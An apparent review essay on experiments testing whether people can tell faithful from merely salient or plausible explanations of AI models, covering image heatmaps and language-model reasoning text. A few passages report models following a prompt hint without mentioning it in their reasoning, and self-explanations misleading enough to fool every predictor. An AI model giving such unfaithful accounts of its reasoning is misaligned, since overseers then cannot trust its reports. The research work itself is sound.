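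- **Concentration.** Raters slightly preferred heatmaps that spread their colour widely to heatmaps that concentrated it in a few places. The correlation between trust and concentration was −0.13.
- **The rater's own answer.** Some explanations were lists of features, such as "muzzle" or "wheel". These got slightly higher ratings when they resembled what raters had written themselves.

The heatmap result does not fit the belief account well. Fifteen of the raters drew boxes around the parts of the image that supported the label. Ratings correlated with the total heat and with the heat outside the boxes, but not with the heat inside them. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that raters may have focused on the background and on salient objects, but they did not measure how salient any object was. A heatmap with a lot of heat outside the boxes also usually has a lot of heat overall, so the raters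 may have responded to the amount of colour, which would be an effect of display salience.

The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the ratings, and used it to choose heatmaps. When it chose the best existing method for each image, average faithfulness was about the same as before. When they instead built new heatmaps purely to maximise the predicted rating, faithfulness fell in one example from 0.098 to 0.033 while the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32. In another, the predicted rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness barely changed. The first example is a small case of what Herman feared would happen if researchers selected explanations by human approval.

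The network also favoured large heatmaps. The new heatmaps did not consistently cover the whole object, so a liking for large coloured areas explains the preference for size at least as well as a wish to see the whole object covered.

### Highlights that seem helpful

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared highlights made by people with those made by machines. Forty people answered questions about short texts and explained their answers, some by highlighting words. Then 136 other people judged whether an AI's answers were right. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, with one kind of explanation or none. The researchers told them that everything came from an AI, including the human highlights. The researchers also limited the machine highlights to 15 words, roughly the human average, so differences in the number of marked words are unlikely to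 explain the results.

Participants found the human highlights more helpful than those from either of two machine methods. They rated human highlights 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. Yet people who saw integrated gradients judged 81% of the answers correctly, compared with 72% for those who saw human highlights and 79% for those who saw no highlights. These differences in accuracy were not significant, but each group had only about 15 people, and Pafla and colleagues say the study was too small to detect small differences in performance.

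People who found the explanations more helpful tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.26. For trust in the AI, the correlation with performance was −0.38. This is partly a result of the design, because half of the AI's answers were wrong and anyone who trusted it was bound to make more mistakes. Overall, people accepted 48% of the wrong answers.

Pafla and colleagues propose that people show "explanation confirmation bias", approving of highlights on the words they would have highlighted themselves. Their main evidence is that people rated human highlights higher in quality than those from integrated gradients only when the AI's answer was right. When an answer is right, readers can probably agree on which words support it. Salience does not predict this pattern, because highlights are no less conspicuous when the answer is wrong.

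But the researchers did not record which words each rater would have highlighted. A simpler explanation is that people liked the human highlights because they made the answer quick to find, which would be an effect of fluency. Highlighting only the AI's answer in the text seemed about as helpful, and both kinds of highlighting saved time compared with integrated gradients. Faithfulness cannot explain the preference, because the human highlights had no connection with the model.

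### When human attention is a good guide to the model

Judging explanations by one's own expectations does less harm if models rely on the same things as people. Janet Hsiao's research group in Hong Kong has used eye tracking to study whether they do. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made maps of where people looked, then ran deletion and insertion tests on them as if they were heatmaps.

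The human maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM's heatmaps for models that label a whole image, but in most tests they were more faithful than the machine heatmaps for models that locate vehicles in driving scenes, even though the viewers knew nothing about how the models worked. The viewers were searching for the same vehicles as the models, which probably helped. The machine heatmaps were also a weak baseline, because Liu and colleagues had to adapt Grad-CAM from its original use with models that label images.

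They then built a method that adjusts eight numbers to make heatmaps look more like human gaze maps. This also made the heatmaps more faithful on most measures for the vehicle models, but usually made them slightly less faithful for the image-labelling models. A reviewer who favours heatmaps that resemble human gaze would therefore tend to choose more faithful ones in the first task but not in the second.

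Even for vehicles, an individual heatmap's similarity to human gaze is a poor guide to its faithfulness. Across images, similarity correlated only weakly with the two models' insertion scores (0.18 and 0.09) and not significantly with their deletion scores. Liu and colleagues used "plausibility" to mean similarity to gaze, and did not ask people to rate the heatmaps.

People also differ in how they explain the same image. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, tracked the eyes of 62 people as they named the objects in images and as they explained their answers. People looked more widely across the images when explaining than when naming objects. Some concentrated on the main object and gave more conceptual explanations, while others explored more of the image and described what they saw. Machine heatmaps were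 most similar to the gaze of the second group.

This complicates Yang and colleagues' theory, which uses one average map for everyone. It also suggests a way to tell the two hypotheses apart. If belief drives approval, the two groups should rate the same heatmap differently. But a red toy is equally conspicuous to both groups, so salience should affect their ratings similarly.

### A predicted preference for edges

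*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a preference based on perception. Each of its 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw heatmaps from one of three methods. Grad-CAM shows important areas in warm colours and unimportant ones in cool colours, LIME highlights whole sections of the image, and guided backpropagation marks mostly edges.

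The researchers believed that human perception favours edges over surfaces, so they preregistered the hypothesis that people would prefer guided backpropagation and perform better with it. They later found that research on this was more divided than they had thought, so they presented their hypotheses as open questions.

Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME did not differ in how much people trusted the classifier and the heatmaps, or in how satisfied they were with the explanations. Grad-CAM helped people most in estimating the classifier's accuracy and predicting its mistakes. Guided backpropagation scored best on mathematical measures of faithfulness, stability, conciseness and overlap with the object. Some of these scores were related to how well people understood the classifier, but often in an unexpected direction. People who saw guided backpropagation also reported more features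 that the classifier seemed to rely on than people who saw LIME did. The edges it marks may have helped them notice more features without increasing their trust.

The lack of a difference in trust is evidence against a strong preference for edges, but the study could have missed a weaker one. Each participant saw only one kind of heatmap, so none could compare them. The sample may also have been too small. Kares and colleagues calculated that they needed 174 people to detect a small to medium effect ($f = 0.175$), but the standard calculation for three separate groups gives about 320.

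An image can also be full of edges without any part being salient, as with a fence in which no single slat stands out. The three methods differ in how they look, which regions they mark, and how faithfully they mark them, so even a clear preference would have been hard to interpret.

Other studies have not found a consistent preference for one style either. Mohseni and colleagues' raters preferred Grad-CAM to LIME, and Kares and colleagues cite two earlier studies with the same result. But in the PASTA study, LIME was among the methods raters preferred most often. If people preferred one style because it was more eye-catching, these results should agree more closely.

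### Did any of these studies separate salience from belief?

The table shows what each study of judgements measured or varied.

| Study | What people judged | Their beliefs | Salience of the marked content | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The AI's label | Measured with drawings | No | No |
| González and colleagues | The model's answer, and the better model | Varied by changing the model | No | No |
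| Mohseni and colleagues | How good the heatmap was | Estimated from other people's marks | No | Assumed |
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | Trust, clarity and other qualities | Measured with boxes and written answers | No | Yes |
| Pafla and colleagues | Helpfulness, quality and trust | Inferred from right and wrong answers | No | No |
| Kares and colleagues | Trust and satisfaction | No | No, only the style of the heatmap | Yes |

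None of these studies used a visual salience map of the bare image to predict ratings. The belief account has more evidence, partly because researchers have measured beliefs but not content salience.

The PASTA data could support such an analysis without new participants, because they already include ratings, faithfulness scores and the raters' own boxes. A researcher would need to run a salience model on the 1,000 images and check whether heatmaps that highlight conspicuous regions get higher ratings than other heatmaps with similar faithfulness, coloured area and overlap with the boxes. Images whose most conspicuous region lies outside the box would be the most informative.

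## Experiments with explanations that ignore or misreport the model

If reviewers judge explanations by faithfulness, they should behave differently when an experimenter replaces a real explanation with one unrelated to the model. If the replacement is a map of whatever stands out in the picture, the experiment can also test whether they respond to salience. Before anyone tried this on people, researchers found that some popular heatmaps had little to do with the models they were supposed to explain.

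### Heatmaps of scrambled models

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a model has learned. A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, a few layers at a time, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. Randomizing the weights destroys what the classifier has learned, so a heatmap that explains the trained classifier should change a great deal.

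In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. The researchers then compared these networks' heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Those from guided backpropagation barely changed, no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values in the heatmaps soon had no correlation with the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after several rounds of scrambling. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken a scrambled classifier's heatmap for a sensible explanation.

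Guided backpropagation's heatmaps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier at all. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a tiny network. It slides a 3×3 filter $w$ over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest to get its output $y$. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

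$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} a_{i+p,\,j+q}\; w_{pq}$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter gave a positive result and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, every $a$ has the same value, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. Along an edge, some are 1 and some are 0, so the gradient there differs from its surroundings. Edges therefore show up in the heatmap even if $w$ is random.

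Such a heatmap depends on local contrast in the picture, as bottom-up salience does, and it can still look like a good explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps by eye and with similarity scores but did not show them to participants, so their tests don't measure how often reviewers are fooled.

Later work made the tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributes the earlier results to the choice of pictures. When a photograph contains one centred object, the heatmaps of a trained network and a random one may both mark that object, which may be correct for the trained network. Yona and Greenfeld instead used pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation then marked only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one, so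 it passed the test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the similarity score. Part of the score for two heatmaps $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a constant. Two identical heatmaps score 1. Two heatmaps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so if both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, they score 0.005. The test treats a low score as a pass, so a method that outputs pure noise passes easily.

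Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on a version of the deletion test that blurs regions instead of removing them. A method can therefore fail the scrambling test and still be more faithful, by another measure, than methods that pass. One reason is that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the explanation will correctly leave the lake unmarked both before and after scrambling.

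Researchers now mostly treat the tests as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes them as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses scrambling as one diagnostic among others.

### Heatmaps from a salient-object detector

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tried the swap on people. They showed 320 lay users photographs with the label a classifier had chosen, and asked whether the label was right. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence in the label. Some users saw nothing more, while each of the others also saw one of four aids:

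- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that most raises the classifier's score for the label;
- a heatmap from PoolNet, a network trained to find the most salient object in a picture, which had no access to the classifier being explained;
- the three most similar training images with the same label.

About half of the users judged photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and the rest judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. The table shows the average percentage of correct judgements.

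| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Confidence and salient-object heatmap | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Confidence and similar images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, participants' scores did not differ significantly between the three kinds of heatmap. Each group had about 32 people, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the half-point gap between Grad-CAM and the salient-object heatmap has a margin of error of roughly 4 points. The result rules out a large benefit from the real heatmap but not a modest one.

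With dog breeds, users of Extremal Perturbation, a real explanation of the classifier, did significantly worse than users of the salient-object heatmap, which is unrelated to the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heatmaps mark a broad region of the dog's body without showing which feature identifies the breed, and that lay users don't know the breeds well enough to work it out. When the researchers altered the dog photographs to fool the classifier, users with any visual aid tended to agree with its mistakes.

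Groups with similar scores can also behave differently. Users of the salient-object heatmap rejected the classifier's label more often than other users did. The classifier was wrong about roughly two thirds of the photographs in the pool, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs. Rejecting more labels may therefore have raised the heatmap users' scores without making them better judges. They may also have rejected more labels because they sensed something odd about the heatmap, but nobody asked them whether they did.

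The swap was also weaker than it sounds. Nguyen and colleagues observed that real heatmaps often marked the main object whether or not the label was right. PoolNet also marks the main object, so the real and unrelated heatmaps may often have covered much the same region.

PoolNet was trained to find whole objects, and part of it was pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, so it is not a bottom-up salience model either. The regions it marks therefore tend to be both conspicuous and plausible, as do those marked by learned gaze predictors such as DeepGaze.

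### A true bottom-up map as the control

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a bottom-up salience map from Itti's work, the kind of map needed to test the salience hypothesis. They included it to check whether any picture beside the photograph would help simply by keeping people engaged.

The study's 1,150 participants had to learn to predict a classifier's output. In each of three sessions, they studied five photographs with the classifier's output and, in most groups, a heatmap. They then predicted its output for seven new photographs without heatmaps, which could have given away the answer. Each person saw at most one kind of heatmap, and each group had about 30 people.

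The first of three tasks used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. The second used one that sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused red foxes with kit foxes. In the two animal tasks, the researchers chose examples so that the classifier was right half the time, which meant that anyone who simply named the animal correctly would match its output only half the time.

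Colin and colleagues scored each group by dividing its accuracy by the accuracy of people who saw no heatmaps. In the last session with huskies and wolves, for example, the Grad-CAM group correctly predicted 84.1% of outputs and the group without heatmaps 62.9%, which gives a score of 1.34. The table shows the scores over all three sessions.

| Heatmap during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
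|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up salience map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradients multiplied by the input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no heatmap with huskies and wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no heatmap with leaves. No method helped with foxes.

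People shown the salience map scored slightly below the baseline on two tasks and slightly above it on the leaves task, and the paper's main text reports no significance test for any of these differences. Colin and colleagues write that the map made people worse at predicting the classifier, and conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The results support this only in part, and it is safer to conclude that the map did not help.

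The husky and wolf task comes closest to directly comparing faithful and conspicuous explanations. The classifier relied on the background, and people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps learned to predict its outputs far better than people shown salience maps, which highlight conspicuous parts of an image but are unrelated to the classifier.

But this does not show that people can recognise a faithful explanation. Suppose someone believes every heatmap they see. They will learn the classifier's real rule from a heatmap that highlights the snow and a false rule from one that highlights the animal. Their predictions will be better with the faithful heatmap, even though they would trust either one equally.

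Colin and colleagues argue that the fox result arose because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, a viewer can't tell whether their shape or their size influenced the classification. Heatmaps were also less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, which supports this explanation.

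They also compared the six real methods' usefulness with their scores on the deletion test, and found at best a weak relationship. On huskies and leaves, the least useful methods were among the most faithful. This comparison can't show that faithfulness is useless to people, because it covers only six methods, which also look quite different from one another. But it suggests that differences in faithfulness between existing methods matter less than whether people can read the heatmap.

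### Random and distorted heatmaps

Few experimenters have used salience maps as a control. In her review, Müller names only three such studies: one by Colin and colleagues, one by Nguyen and colleagues, and a 2023 study by Fel and colleagues that used a similar prediction task.

Other researchers replaced the heatmap with randomly chosen areas, which is closer to a placebo because random areas are neither faithful nor reliably conspicuous. Müller describes two such studies. Lu and colleagues (2021) showed people only part of each picture, and people identified the pictures better when a heatmap method had chosen the part. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) used heatmaps to teach people to tell similar categories apart, and people learned more from real heatmaps than from random areas.

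Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) found that people estimating ages from photographs of faces with a model's help were about as accurate with random or distorted heatmaps as with real ones. Müller suggests that the participants already knew where to look on a face, and that the hard part was estimating age from wrinkles.

Studies of "bad" heatmaps often define them as heatmaps that mark regions people consider irrelevant. Researchers sometimes produce these by training a classifier to rely on the background, so the heatmap may be implausible but perfectly faithful to the classifier. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) found that heatmaps highlighting sensible regions led people to agree with a classifier whether or not it was right. This is evidence that plausible heatmaps are persuasive, but we can learn little from it about faithfulness.

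In a 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, participants had to decide whether to recommend a classifier, including one with scrambled weights. According to Müller, heatmaps helped people evaluate a classifier that relied on a misleading cue in its training images, but not one with scrambled weights. When the weights were scrambled, people tended to ignore the heatmaps and go by the classifier's labels. This was sensible, since the labels were enough to show that the classifier didn't work.

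### Making an explanation gradually less correct

Swapping one heatmap for another usually changes both appearance and faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by changing only the position of the marks. They also chose a task where knowledge of the world didn't help.

The 200 participants saw wavy lines, each 200 points long, and predicted whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. The class depended on a 30-point stretch where the researchers had added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The rest of the line varied at random, with peaks and valleys of similar size, so the deciding stretch was hard to find without help. A heatmap over the line supposedly showed which points had mattered to the AI. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation would be.

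Each participant saw heatmaps at one of four levels of correctness. At 100%, the marks covered the deciding stretch. At 70%, the researchers shifted them so that about 21 of the 30 marked points lay on it and 9 beside it. The colours and smoothness stayed the same at every level. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each one, then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

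| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did significantly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more from 70% to 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the true difference could plausibly be from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2.

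With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than guessing. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. Incorrect marks therefore seem to have kept people from discovering the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

This experiment separates faithfulness from display salience better than any of the image studies, because the marks were equally vivid at every level of faithfulness and people's performance still changed. The researchers did not measure how conspicuous the marked parts of the line were, but the random peaks and valleys resembled the deciding ones, so content salience probably differed little.

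How people judged incorrect heatmaps is less clear. After the task, 59% of those with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those with heatmaps at 70% correctness and 37% of those at 55%, although both groups had predicted the AI little better than chance. Ratings fell with correctness, but less sharply than performance did.

People's ratings reliably matched their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. In that condition, the five ratings, which covered understanding, helpfulness and similar qualities, had correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 with accuracy. At other levels of heatmap correctness, most correlations were near zero. Even with correct heatmaps, the ratings of people who got fewer than 16 answers right had almost no relation to their scores. These analyses were exploratory and the groups were small. If the pattern holds, high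 ratings are least informative about a reviewer's accuracy when the explanation is wrong.

Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so it is unclear why people with incorrect heatmaps did badly. The marks may have misled them, or the task may have been nearly impossible without help and the marks gave them too little information.

### Unable to tell, or no need to tell?

Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet result has two possible explanations. People may be unable to detect that a heatmap is unrelated to the classifier, or they may not have needed the heatmap, because their task was to decide whether a label fitted a photograph, which they could do by looking at the photograph.

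There is good evidence that users didn't need the heatmap to judge the label. For ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, Nguyen and colleagues found little connection between how well each real heatmap overlapped with the object and how often users judged the label correctly. Many users succeeded even when the heatmap largely missed the object. Müller, Thoß and colleagues also argue, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, that classifying a fully visible picture may be the wrong task for testing heatmaps. In Müller's review of the wider literature, heatmaps helped mainly when the question was about the AI, such as whether it relied on a misleading cue, and rarely when it was about the picture.

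Müller and colleagues hid everything outside the region marked by the heatmap and asked people what the picture showed, so people had to rely on the heatmap. But they could answer correctly from any region that let them recognise the scene, including regions the classifier never used. A task like this tests faithfulness only if the correct answer depends on the classifier, as it did in Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf task, where the type of heatmap made a large difference.

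This doesn't show that people can detect unfaithfulness when they need to. Each user in Nguyen and colleagues' study saw one output per photograph and only one type of heatmap, so even attentive users had little evidence to judge it by. Baer and colleagues' participants had more evidence because they learned the AI's answer 20 times, but the feedback gave only the class, not which part of the line had decided it. Someone who kept guessing wrong could blame the heatmap, the difficulty of the rule or themselves.

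Participants in these three studies did not have to judge whether a heatmap was accurate. The results show that faithful explanations can improve people's predictions, and that people do not always notice how little they have learned from unfaithful ones. Whether people could identify the unfaithful explanation, given good evidence about the model, remains untested.

### Equal performance is not equal liking

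The salience hypothesis is about approval, which neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Colin and colleagues measured. Users who scored 72.06% with the salient-object heatmap tied with the Grad-CAM group in accuracy, but they may have liked their heatmap much more or much less than the Grad-CAM group liked theirs.

Other experiments show that people can value explanations without performing well with them. In *HIVE*, where people found most explanations for wrong predictions convincing, another task showed them four predictions for a picture, each with an explanation. The researchers hid the class names, so people had to use the explanations to find the correct prediction. They succeeded only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet they preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without only if it was between 6.2% and 10.9% more accurate. Conversely, Kares and colleagues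 found that some heatmaps helped people more than others but did not lead to more trust.

Studies also disagree about whether wrong explanations reduce trust. Baer and colleagues cite three in which explanations increased trust even when they were incorrect, and two in which nonsensical or inaccurate explanations could reduce it. An explanation can be wrong about the model and still look sensible, and a salience map of a photograph usually marks something worth looking at. If Colin and colleagues had also asked participants in their husky and wolf task to rate the heatmaps, they could have checked whether people rated the salience map as highly as Grad-CAM while learning far less from it.

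## Experiments on written explanations and reasoning text

Language models usually explain their answers in sentences, either in reasoning text, which can influence the answer, or in a justification written afterwards. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such justifications are introspection, because a model produces them like any other text and has no special access to the process behind its answer.

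Reasoning text can also leave out what drove the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) describe earlier tests in which researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as an expert's supposed opinion. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

In prose, content salience is a property of sentences rather than image regions. A sentence might stand out because it is much longer than those around it, or because it is the only one with numbers. If readers judge by salience, they should overestimate how much the model relied on such sentences.

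### Which sentences did the model depend on?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote reasoning texts for 15 school-level maths problems and solved all of them. To find out whether a target sentence depended on an earlier one, the researchers deleted the earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. The target depended on the earlier sentence if its meaning changed:

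$$M(x \setminus c) \not\approx M(x)$$

Here $x$ is the maths problem followed by all the reasoning before the target, $x \setminus c$ is the same text without the earlier sentence $c$, and $M$ is the sentence the model writes next.

The model always chose the most probable next word, so random variation could not change the target sentence. Another AI model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only clear cases. They could not test the sentence directly before the target, because the model would write it again after they deleted it.

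Eighty people with university degrees answered the same 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a model's reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when deleted. As a hint, people saw the beginning of the sentence that replaced the target.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options include a sentence that restates the numbers and one that reads "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The correct answer is the "Hmm" sentence, because without it the model started to discuss what to work out first.

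People answered 29.0% of the questions correctly on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best score was 48% and the worst 12%. Education, a science background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. The scores varied somewhat more than guessing would produce, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points instead of about 6, so some people were probably a little better than others.

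Pooling the participants' answers helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. These choices were right 40% of the time according to the results section, or 42% according to the abstract. Across all 50 questions, the most popular choice was also right 40% of the time. If the popular choices had been unrelated to the right answers, they would have done that well only about once in 70 attempts. Readers therefore seem to share some insight into the reasoning, but not enough to rely on.

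Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% for Qwen3's. The Qwen3 result is below chance, which suggests that something about these texts led people to choose the wrong sentences. But only about half of the questions used Qwen3's texts, so a few misleading questions could explain the low accuracy.

The deletion test also measures influence narrowly, because it records whether the next sentence changes but not whether the final answer does. Deleting "let me break this down" may only change the order in which the model works through the problem. A sentence that restates the numbers may look unimportant because the same numbers are still in the question. Deletion tests on photographs have the same weakness.

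### Which sentences did people choose?

Levy and colleagues did not analyse what made some sentences more attractive than others, so their study shows that people misjudge the influence of sentences but does not show that conspicuous ones mislead them. They published eight questions on which at least half of the participants made the same choice, and that choice was right in four.

In most of these questions, people chose a sentence on the same topic as the target. One target contains the calculation "Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20", and people chose a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. But a near copy of that sentence comes right before the target, so deleting the sentence they chose made no difference. The correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep."

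In another question, the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" People chose a calculation of a discounted price, but the correct answer was the opening words, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted those words, the model no longer wrote the target sentence and went straight to the total cost.

These choices seem to reflect plausibility more than salience, because people chose the sentences that would matter if a person had written the reasoning. In the sheep question, they passed over the only option that contained a number. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because readers would ignore filler such as "Okay, let's see" whether they were judging by salience or plausibility. It is both inconspicuous and apparently irrelevant. Nearness may matter too, since in five of the eight questions people chose the option closest to the target. The interface marked all four options,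 so differences in how they were displayed are unlikely to explain the choices.

### How much does the wording reveal?

People might do badly on this test because something misleads them, or because the wording of a sentence contains too little information about its influence. Du and colleagues measured how much information the wording contains, but with AI judges instead of people. They defined a reasoning step's influence as its advantage:

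$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from the text so far, $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability after the model has added step $a$. The researchers estimated both by having the model continue from each point 50 times.

Two steps from one geometry solution show why this is hard to judge by reading. One flagged a possible mistake in how the model had set up the problem, and the other flagged a possible mistake in the coordinates of point A. Both read like routine self-checking, but the first left the probability unchanged and the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

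Steps like the second are rare. Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set very likely changed the probability by more than 0.1. The AI judges had to rank these steps above the rest. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

Training the judges for the task helped, mainly when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer. Trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 in those cases, with a ceiling of about 0.6, but only 0.065 to 0.10 when the answer was right, with a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64. Part of the gap may exist because the influential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

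If judges trained for this task find so little information in the wording, people's low scores are weak evidence of any particular bias. However, a lack of information would lead people to guess and score near chance, so it cannot explain why they scored below chance on Qwen3's texts.

Stated reasoning steps can still affect a model's answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) altered a model's internal representation of a stated step and checked whether its answer changed accordingly. For Qwen3-4B, it did in 78.3% of 851 cases, compared with at most 12.5% when random positions were altered instead. Editing the written step changed the answer more often, in 88.2% of cases, so tests that edit text may overstate how much a model relies on what it has written.

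This result is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that influential steps are rare. Even if a model needs a step, the step's advantage is close to zero when the model was almost certain to write it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped other AI models predict the explaining models' behaviour. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and 15% of those from two small ones, were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. The predictors were not people, so we don't know whether human reviewers would benefit as much.

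### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Most experiments on written explanations test whether people can tell that an answer is wrong, not whether they can spot an unfaithful explanation.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

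There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of the following:

- DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning text;
- a summary of that text by another model;
- a one-sided explanation, which a different model wrote afterwards to defend the answer;
- a two-sided explanation, also written afterwards, with arguments for and against the answer.

The last column of the table shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

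| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text, summaries and one-sided explanations can all make it harder for people to detect wrong answers. Their figures support this only for one-sided explanations. People accepted wrong answers about as often with reasoning text as with no explanation, and slightly less often with a summary. Reasoning text also made them accept more right answers.

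People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided explanations. This group accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same as the group without explanations, so two-sided explanations did not simply make people more suspicious. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of less than about 14 points could be due to chance, and the largest difference in that column is 11 points. Across all answers, people were as accurate with the reasoning text as with two-sided explanations.

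The helpfulness ratings are the most relevant part of this study because they concern how the AI reached its answer. People gave the highest ratings to the one-sided explanations, although a different model wrote these after DeepSeek-R1 had answered. They gave the lowest ratings to the reasoning text, the only material that DeepSeek-R1 itself produced while reaching its answer. The researchers did not measure how faithful the reasoning text was, so we can't conclude that people preferred the less faithful explanation.

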